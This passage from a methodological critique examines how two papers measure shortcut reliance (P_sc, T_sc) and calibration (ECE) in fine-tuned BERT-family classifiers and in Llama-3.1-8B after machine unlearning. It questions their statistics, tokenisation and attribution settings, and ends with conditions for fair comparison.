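BERT's lead over DeBERTa also depends heavily on which tasks are included. The two models are tied without CoLA, where BERT's share is 13 points higher. Leaving out Irony instead, where BERT's share is 14 points lower, would increase the lead to about 4 points. Because dropping one of the eight tasks can change the gap this much, the average is a poor basis for ranking models.

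Some differences on single tasks are more reliable. On SST-2, the shares correspond to 775 shortcut-cued predictions out of 872 for BERT and 740 for DeBERTa. Both models classify the same sentences, so the comparison depends only on sentences where exactly one model's prediction is shortcut-cued. There can be at most 229 of these, and even with that many, the gap of 35 would be 2.3 standard errors. The other four models have between 731 and 741 shortcut-cued predictions, so their order on SST-2 is not meaningful.

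Ravuru and Srivastava also found that BERT depended on more of their verified patterns than RoBERTa did, but they used inference data, and inference isn't one of these eight tasks.

### Two copies of one model

The calculation for SST-2 covers only the error from testing on a limited number of sentences. Randomness in training adds more error. Fine-tuning normally starts with random weights in the layer that chooses the label and goes through the texts in random order, so two runs produce slightly different models. Bihani and Rayz report averages over five runs per task, but not how much the runs differed.

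Attributions can vary a lot between models that differ only in their random starting weights. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared such models, keeping the design, data and training schedule the same, and found that their attributions ranked the tokens differently even when their predictions were identical.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compares four such copies. It measures the overlap between the top quarter of tokens in two copies with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. With a standard attribution method based on attention, the index was between 0.33 and 0.44. At 0.33, two sets of equal size have half of their tokens in common. The paper's own method raised the index to between 0.41 and 0.56, so many of the top tokens still differed between copies.

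P_sc uses a different method, integrated gradients (IG). But *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) ran a similar test on ten BERT models that differed only in their random weights, and found that gradient-based methods gave less consistent results than the method it proposes.

This doesn't prove that P_sc is equally unstable. If one copy relies on "awesome" where another relies on "!", and both are head words, the prediction counts as shortcut-cued either way. Disagreements in opposite directions can also cancel out over hundreds of texts. The spread between runs could be one point or five, and the published averages don't show it. Readers can't interpret a 1.6-point gap between BERT and DeBERTa without knowing that spread.

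### Tokenisers and attribution settings

Models also differ in how they split text into tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for computing attributions, gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". If "spending" is a head word for business news, neither piece matches it. A model whose tokeniser keeps the word whole could match on the same story, even if both models rely on the word equally.

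Splitting also affects the ranking. Two pieces of one important word can take two of the top three places, leaving room for only one other word. Merging the pieces into whole words avoids this, but researchers must then decide whether to add the pieces' scores, average them or take the largest. Adding favours words with many pieces, while averaging can rank a word low if only one of its pieces scores high. Bihani and Rayz count matches on sub-words as grammar-cued, so they evidently left at least some words in pieces.

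RoBERTa and BART are the easiest pair to compare because they use the same vocabulary of word pieces. Their shares on Irony are 83.8% and 72.2%, and tokenisation can't explain that gap. BERT and ALBERT each have a different vocabulary, so their shares could differ from RoBERTa's partly because they split hashtags and usernames differently.

A second problem is the IG baseline. An all-zero embedding is supposed to represent the absence of input, but it may not be equally neutral for every model. IG multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, so a baseline of zeros tends to give higher scores to tokens with large embeddings, and which tokens these are depends on the model. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) similarly argue in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations* that fixed baselines introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that don't match how the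 model behaves. Their examples are images, but the reasoning applies to any fixed baseline.

The effect also depends on the layer. BERT adds position information to its word embeddings and then rescales the resulting vectors, which makes them much more similar in size. A baseline of zeros applied after that step removes both the word and its position. DeBERTa keeps content and position separate, so zeroing the content can leave the position information in place. The same setting would therefore represent no text in BERT but a text of blank words in known positions in DeBERTa.

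Finally, these models add special markers at the start and end of a text. A marker can never be a head word, so if one is among the top three tokens, only two real tokens remain to match. Bihani and Rayz don't mention removing the markers. If BERT's markers got high scores more often than BART's, BERT's share would be too low compared with BART's.

### Why accuracy affects the share

Two models can give every token the same attribution and still have different shares, because P_sc compares the top tokens with the head words of the *predicted* label. In "The plot is thin but the cast shines!", suppose both models give the tokens the same attributions and rank "shines", "thin" and "!" highest. If "!" is a head word for "positive" and none of the three is a head word for "negative", the prediction is shortcut-cued for a model that predicts "positive" but not for one that predicts "negative".

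This matters because the five models clearly make different predictions on tasks other than AG News. On AG News, their predictions must be nearly the same, since their F1 scores are all close to 95. Multiplying T_sc by P_sc gives the F1 scores below.

| Dataset | ALBERT | BART | BERT | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 58 | 60 | 39 | 65 | 34 |
| Emotion | 51 | 75 | 30 | 77 | 44 |
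| TREC | 89 | 94 | 73 | 94 | 69 |

BERT and RoBERTa seem to have learned these three tasks badly, perhaps because three passes through the data at a low learning rate were too few. RoBERTa's F1 on Irony is only 34, so it probably gave most of the tweets the same label. In that case, its share of 83.8% is mainly a comparison with one list of head words, whereas DeBERTa's 86.1% involves both lists. The two shares are similar even though RoBERTa had hardly learned to detect irony and DeBERTa had made some progress.

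### What T_sc adds

Bihani and Rayz try to take performance into account with a second measure, the shortcut trade-off:

T_sc = F1 / P_sc

A higher T_sc is supposed to mean that a model performs better while relying less on shortcuts. On SST-2, DeBERTa's F1 of about 95 and share of 84.9% give a T_sc of 1.12, while BERT's lower F1 and higher share give 1.03. DeBERTa is already better on both F1 and share, so T_sc adds nothing to this comparison.

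T_sc alone is misleading when it ranks models differently from P_sc, the share of predictions cued by shortcuts. On Irony, BERT's share is lower than ALBERT's (71.7% against 80.0%), but its T_sc is worse (0.55 against 0.72). BERT looks more dependent on shortcuts by T_sc because its F1 is only 39, compared with ALBERT's 58.

This is likely to happen often, because F1 usually varies more than P_sc. On Emotion, the highest share is 1.2 times the lowest, but the highest F1 is about 2.5 times the lowest. T_sc therefore mostly ranks the models by F1. RoBERTa has the second-lowest share on this task but the second-worst T_sc.

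The ratio can also be the same for very different models. A model with an F1 of 90 and a share of 90% has a T_sc of 1, and so does a model with an F1 of 45 and a share of 45%, but these are not obviously the same trade-off. Dividing by P_sc also doesn't make tasks comparable, because P_sc has a different chance share on each task. CoLA has the highest T_sc for every model, at 1.28 to 1.66, mainly because its shares are low.

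### Calibration and the reliability paradox

The main claim of *The Reliability Paradox* concerns expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into groups, called bins, by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 30 (75%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both gaps add to the ECE.

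Bihani and Rayz's formula for ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, so it penalises predictions that are accurate but underconfident. In their discussion, they wrongly write that it doesn't. DeBERTa can have an ECE of 0.03 on TREC despite several underconfident bins only if those bins contain few predictions or their gaps are small. Bihani and Rayz also write that ECE can be low when a model is highly overconfident. That can be true when the overconfidence is limited to a small group of predictions, but not when the model is highly overconfident overall, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence.

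A model can have a low ECE and still rely on shortcuts. The earlier rule that predicts the label from "!" alone was 90% accurate on its own collection and 50% accurate on a website where the mark was equally common in both kinds of review. If the rule is always 90% confident, its ECE is zero on the collection and 0.40 on the website. This example establishes the modest version of the paradox, that good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of which cues a model uses.

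The bolder version of the claim is that better-calibrated models rely on *more* shortcuts. If so, models with a lower ECE should have a higher P_sc, so the two should correlate negatively. Bihani and Rayz base the claim on T_sc instead, which should then correlate positively with ECE. The table gives rank correlations over the five models on each task.

| Dataset | Labels | Range of ECE | ECE and P_sc | ECE and T_sc |
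|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2 | 0.11–0.22 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.44–0.47 | −0.63 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 2 | 0.36–0.48 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Irony | 2 | 0.14–0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 0.02–0.09 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 4 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.02–0.39 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.01 for all | – | – |

With P_sc, the predicted pattern is clear only on CoLA and SST-2. With five models, even a correlation of 0.9 is not significant at the 5% level, so neither result is strong evidence. With T_sc, the claim looks better supported on CoLA, SST-2 and Irony, but the results on Emotion and TREC strongly contradict it. On TREC, the ranking is exactly the reverse of the prediction, though that partly depends on RoBERTa's suspect share.

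The irony task illustrates what is probably happening. BERT and RoBERTa have by far the lowest ECE on this task (0.15 and 0.14) and by far the lowest T_sc, but their shares are at opposite ends of the table (71.7% and 83.8%). Both also have a very low F1. Even without shortcuts, a model that has hardly learned a task may have little confidence in its predictions, which keeps its ECE low, and its low F1 lowers its T_sc.

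Averages over the tasks don't support the claim either. RoBERTa has the lowest mean ECE, at 0.17, but the second-lowest mean share. BERT and BART both have a mean ECE of about 0.20, although they rank at the top and bottom by P_sc.

### A problem with the ECE figures

The ECE values for SST-2 are hard to believe. DeBERTa has an F1 of about 95 on this task, and so an accuracy close to 95%, but an ECE of 0.47. With two labels, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 50%, so even if DeBERTa were only 50% confident in every prediction, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be about 45 points. Confident mistakes could raise the ECE to 0.47, but DeBERTa's average confidence in its correct predictions would still have to be no more than about 56%, which would be very odd for a fine-tuned model that is nearly always right.

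One possible explanation is that Bihani and Rayz used the probability of the *positive* label as the confidence of every prediction. Suppose a classifier is always 97% confident and is right 97% of the time, and half of its predictions are negative. Its true ECE is zero. With this mistake, its negative predictions are assigned a confidence of 3% but have an accuracy of 97%. This 94-point gap on half of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.47.

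Several other results fit this explanation:

- Every ECE on the four two-label tasks is at least 0.11. On the tasks with more labels, all but one are at most 0.11.
- On SST-2, the models with higher F1 scores also have higher ECEs. Better models would normally have smaller gaps, but this mistake makes the gap grow with accuracy and confidence.
- Bihani and Rayz report that fine-tuning made the models increasingly miscalibrated on SST-2, even though it must have raised their accuracy from near 50% to above 90%.

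This is a guess, and only the code could confirm it. The high ECE on Hate could be genuine, since the models' F1 there is only about 62. But if the guess is right, ECE and T_sc have a correlation of 0.89 on SST-2 simply because both go up when a model gets more accurate.

### Before and after unlearning

Shukla and Modi avoid many of these difficulties by using P_sc to compare versions of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which all share the same tokeniser and design. They wanted to know whether machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining from scratch, changes how a model makes decisions.

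The original model has no information about the fictitious authors in TOFU, Shukla and Modi's multiple-choice test. Shukla and Modi fine-tuned it on all the authors, then used four algorithms to try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget, and gradient difference also trains it to keep doing well on the rest. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train it to avoid its old answers, and DPO also trains it to prefer an alternative. For comparison, Shukla and Modi trained "retained" models on data that excluded the authors to be forgotten.

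The table gives P_sc on questions about the authors to be forgotten (F) and the remaining authors (R).

| Model | 1%, F | 1%, R | 5%, F | 5%, R | 10%, F | 10%, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Trained on all authors | 87.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Retained | 82.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 82.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
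| Gradient difference | 82.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| NPO | 82.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| DPO | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

Shukla and Modi conclude that reliance on shortcuts rises after unlearning while calibration stays good. The shares rose above those of the fully trained model in all 16 comparisons at 5% and 10%, but at 1% they fell on the forgotten authors and hardly changed on the others.

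The retained models are a better comparison, and they make the conclusion much weaker. On the remaining authors at 5%, the retained model's share is 92.5%, higher than that of any of the four unlearned models. At 10%, the unlearned models have higher shares, but only by a single step of 2.5 points. So most of the rise also appears in models that never went through unlearning.

The conclusion about calibration also holds better for some methods than for others. The fully trained model had an ECE of about 0.04 on the remaining authors, compared with 0.52 for the original. After unlearning 10%, DPO's ECE was 0.05, but NPO's was 0.10, gradient difference's was 0.13 and gradient ascent's was 0.21. Gradient ascent also reduced the model's accuracy to 23.5%, no better than guessing. That model's share was 92.5%, the same as for the three models that could still answer about half of the questions.

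#### How many predictions are behind each share

The shares move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would if each came from 40 predictions, but Shukla and Modi do not give the number in the main text or the appendix. Accuracies on the 1% forget set move in the same steps, so that set probably has 40 questions. Shukla and Modi may have used 40 questions from each of the larger sets too, to save computing time.

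With 40 predictions, a share of 85% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 11 points, and a share of 90% has a margin of about 9. Testing the models on the same questions can make comparisons more precise, but not precise enough here. DPO's rise from 85.0% to 92.5% on the remaining authors at 10% is a difference of three predictions. Even if no other predictions changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The largest rise over the fully trained model in the table is four predictions, and four changes would all be in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

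The retained models show how much the shares can vary. The models trained on 99%, 95% and 90% of the same data have shares of 82.5%, 97.5% and 82.5% on the forgotten authors. It is hard to think of a reason why a model trained without 5% of the authors should use more shortcuts than one trained without 1% or 10%.

ECE is also unreliable on small samples. Shukla and Modi report in their appendix that the fully trained model's ECE on the 1% forget set was 0.17 with 10 bins and 0.30 with 100. They recognise that the difference results from having too few predictions in each bin, and use 10 bins for their main results. Bihani and Rayz don't say how many bins they used, so ECE values from the two papers aren't comparable.

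#### Why the original model already scores 80% to 85%

The original model's high share is the most informative result in the table, because this model could not have learned any cues from TOFU. The share may be high partly because Shukla and Modi compare ten tokens instead of three with the head words. The way they choose the head words may also contribute.

The label in their LMI calculation is apparently the letter of the answer. In the appendix, "does" has an LMI of 0.058 for one question whose answer is A and 0.042 for another whose answer is D. They shuffled the four options at random, so any association between a word and a letter must be an accident of the shuffling. The head words would then be mostly common words that happened to go with a letter, and the experiment would resemble a control with shuffled labels. A share of 80% to 85% would not be surprising.

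The original model's predictions also seem one-sided. Its accuracy on the remaining authors was 26%, but its F1 was only about 0.14. Choosing letters evenly at random would give an accuracy of about 25% and an F1 of about 0.25, while always choosing the same letter would give 25% and 0.10. So the model probably picked one letter most of the time, and its share depends mainly on that letter's list.

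Shukla and Modi also give examples of matches. After DPO, the model correctly answered a question about how a fictitious author's family background influences his writing about parenting, and the matching tokens were "does" and "about". Shukla and Modi take this to mean that the model relied on these words rather than on the author's name or on words such as "parenting". But the examples list only the tokens that matched, and the other eight tokens in the top ten could include the name.

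#### The case for reading P_sc only comparatively

Shukla and Modi interpret a share more cautiously than Bihani and Rayz do. They regard a match as partial evidence that a model relied on a correlation, not as proof that a shortcut drove the prediction. They therefore base their argument on how P_sc changes between versions of the model. They add that changing k or the LMI cut-off moves every model's share in the same direction and doesn't change the models' ranking.

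Comparing models by their shares is sound in general. Changing the cut-off would raise or lower every model's share, so the level is partly arbitrary, but a difference between two versions of one model could still be meaningful. The claim that the models' order stays the same needs evidence, and the paper gives no figures for other values of k or other cut-offs. Many of the models differ by only one prediction out of 40, so it would be surprising if their order never changed. Comparing models also doesn't remove errors that affect them differently, such as a change in which letters they tend to choose.

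They don't rely on T_sc, because F1 fell after unlearning and would have lowered T_sc anyway. Another reason not to rely on it is that the T_sc values printed for the 10% setting don't match the formula. The fully trained model's F1 of 0.699 and share of 85.0% on the remaining authors should give 0.82, but the table has 0.43.

### Conditions for a like-for-like comparison

A difference between two models' shares is much easier to interpret if the researchers do the following:

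1. **Use one list of whole words.** They should calculate the head words once, from the training set, and merge each model's word pieces in the same way before ranking them. They should also remove the special markers.
2. **Match the attribution settings.** The baseline, the layer and the type of output should be as similar as the models' designs allow. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline, such as mask tokens, would show whether the ranking depends on that choice.
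3. **Compare predictions with the same label.** On texts where both models predict the same label, they face the same head words and the same chance share. Any remaining difference must come from the attributions. The models should also have learned the task about equally well, since a poorly trained model may agree with a good one on only an unusual subset of texts.
4. **Test enough texts, and pair them.** At shares near 85%, detecting a difference of 4 points takes roughly 600 texts per model if the models read different texts, and usually fewer if they read the same ones. The number of texts on which only one of the models has a match should be reported along with the shares.
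5. **Train each model several times and report the spread.** The gap between two models should be clearly larger than the gaps between copies of the same model.
6. **Report F1 and P_sc separately.** Dividing one by the other hides which of them changed.
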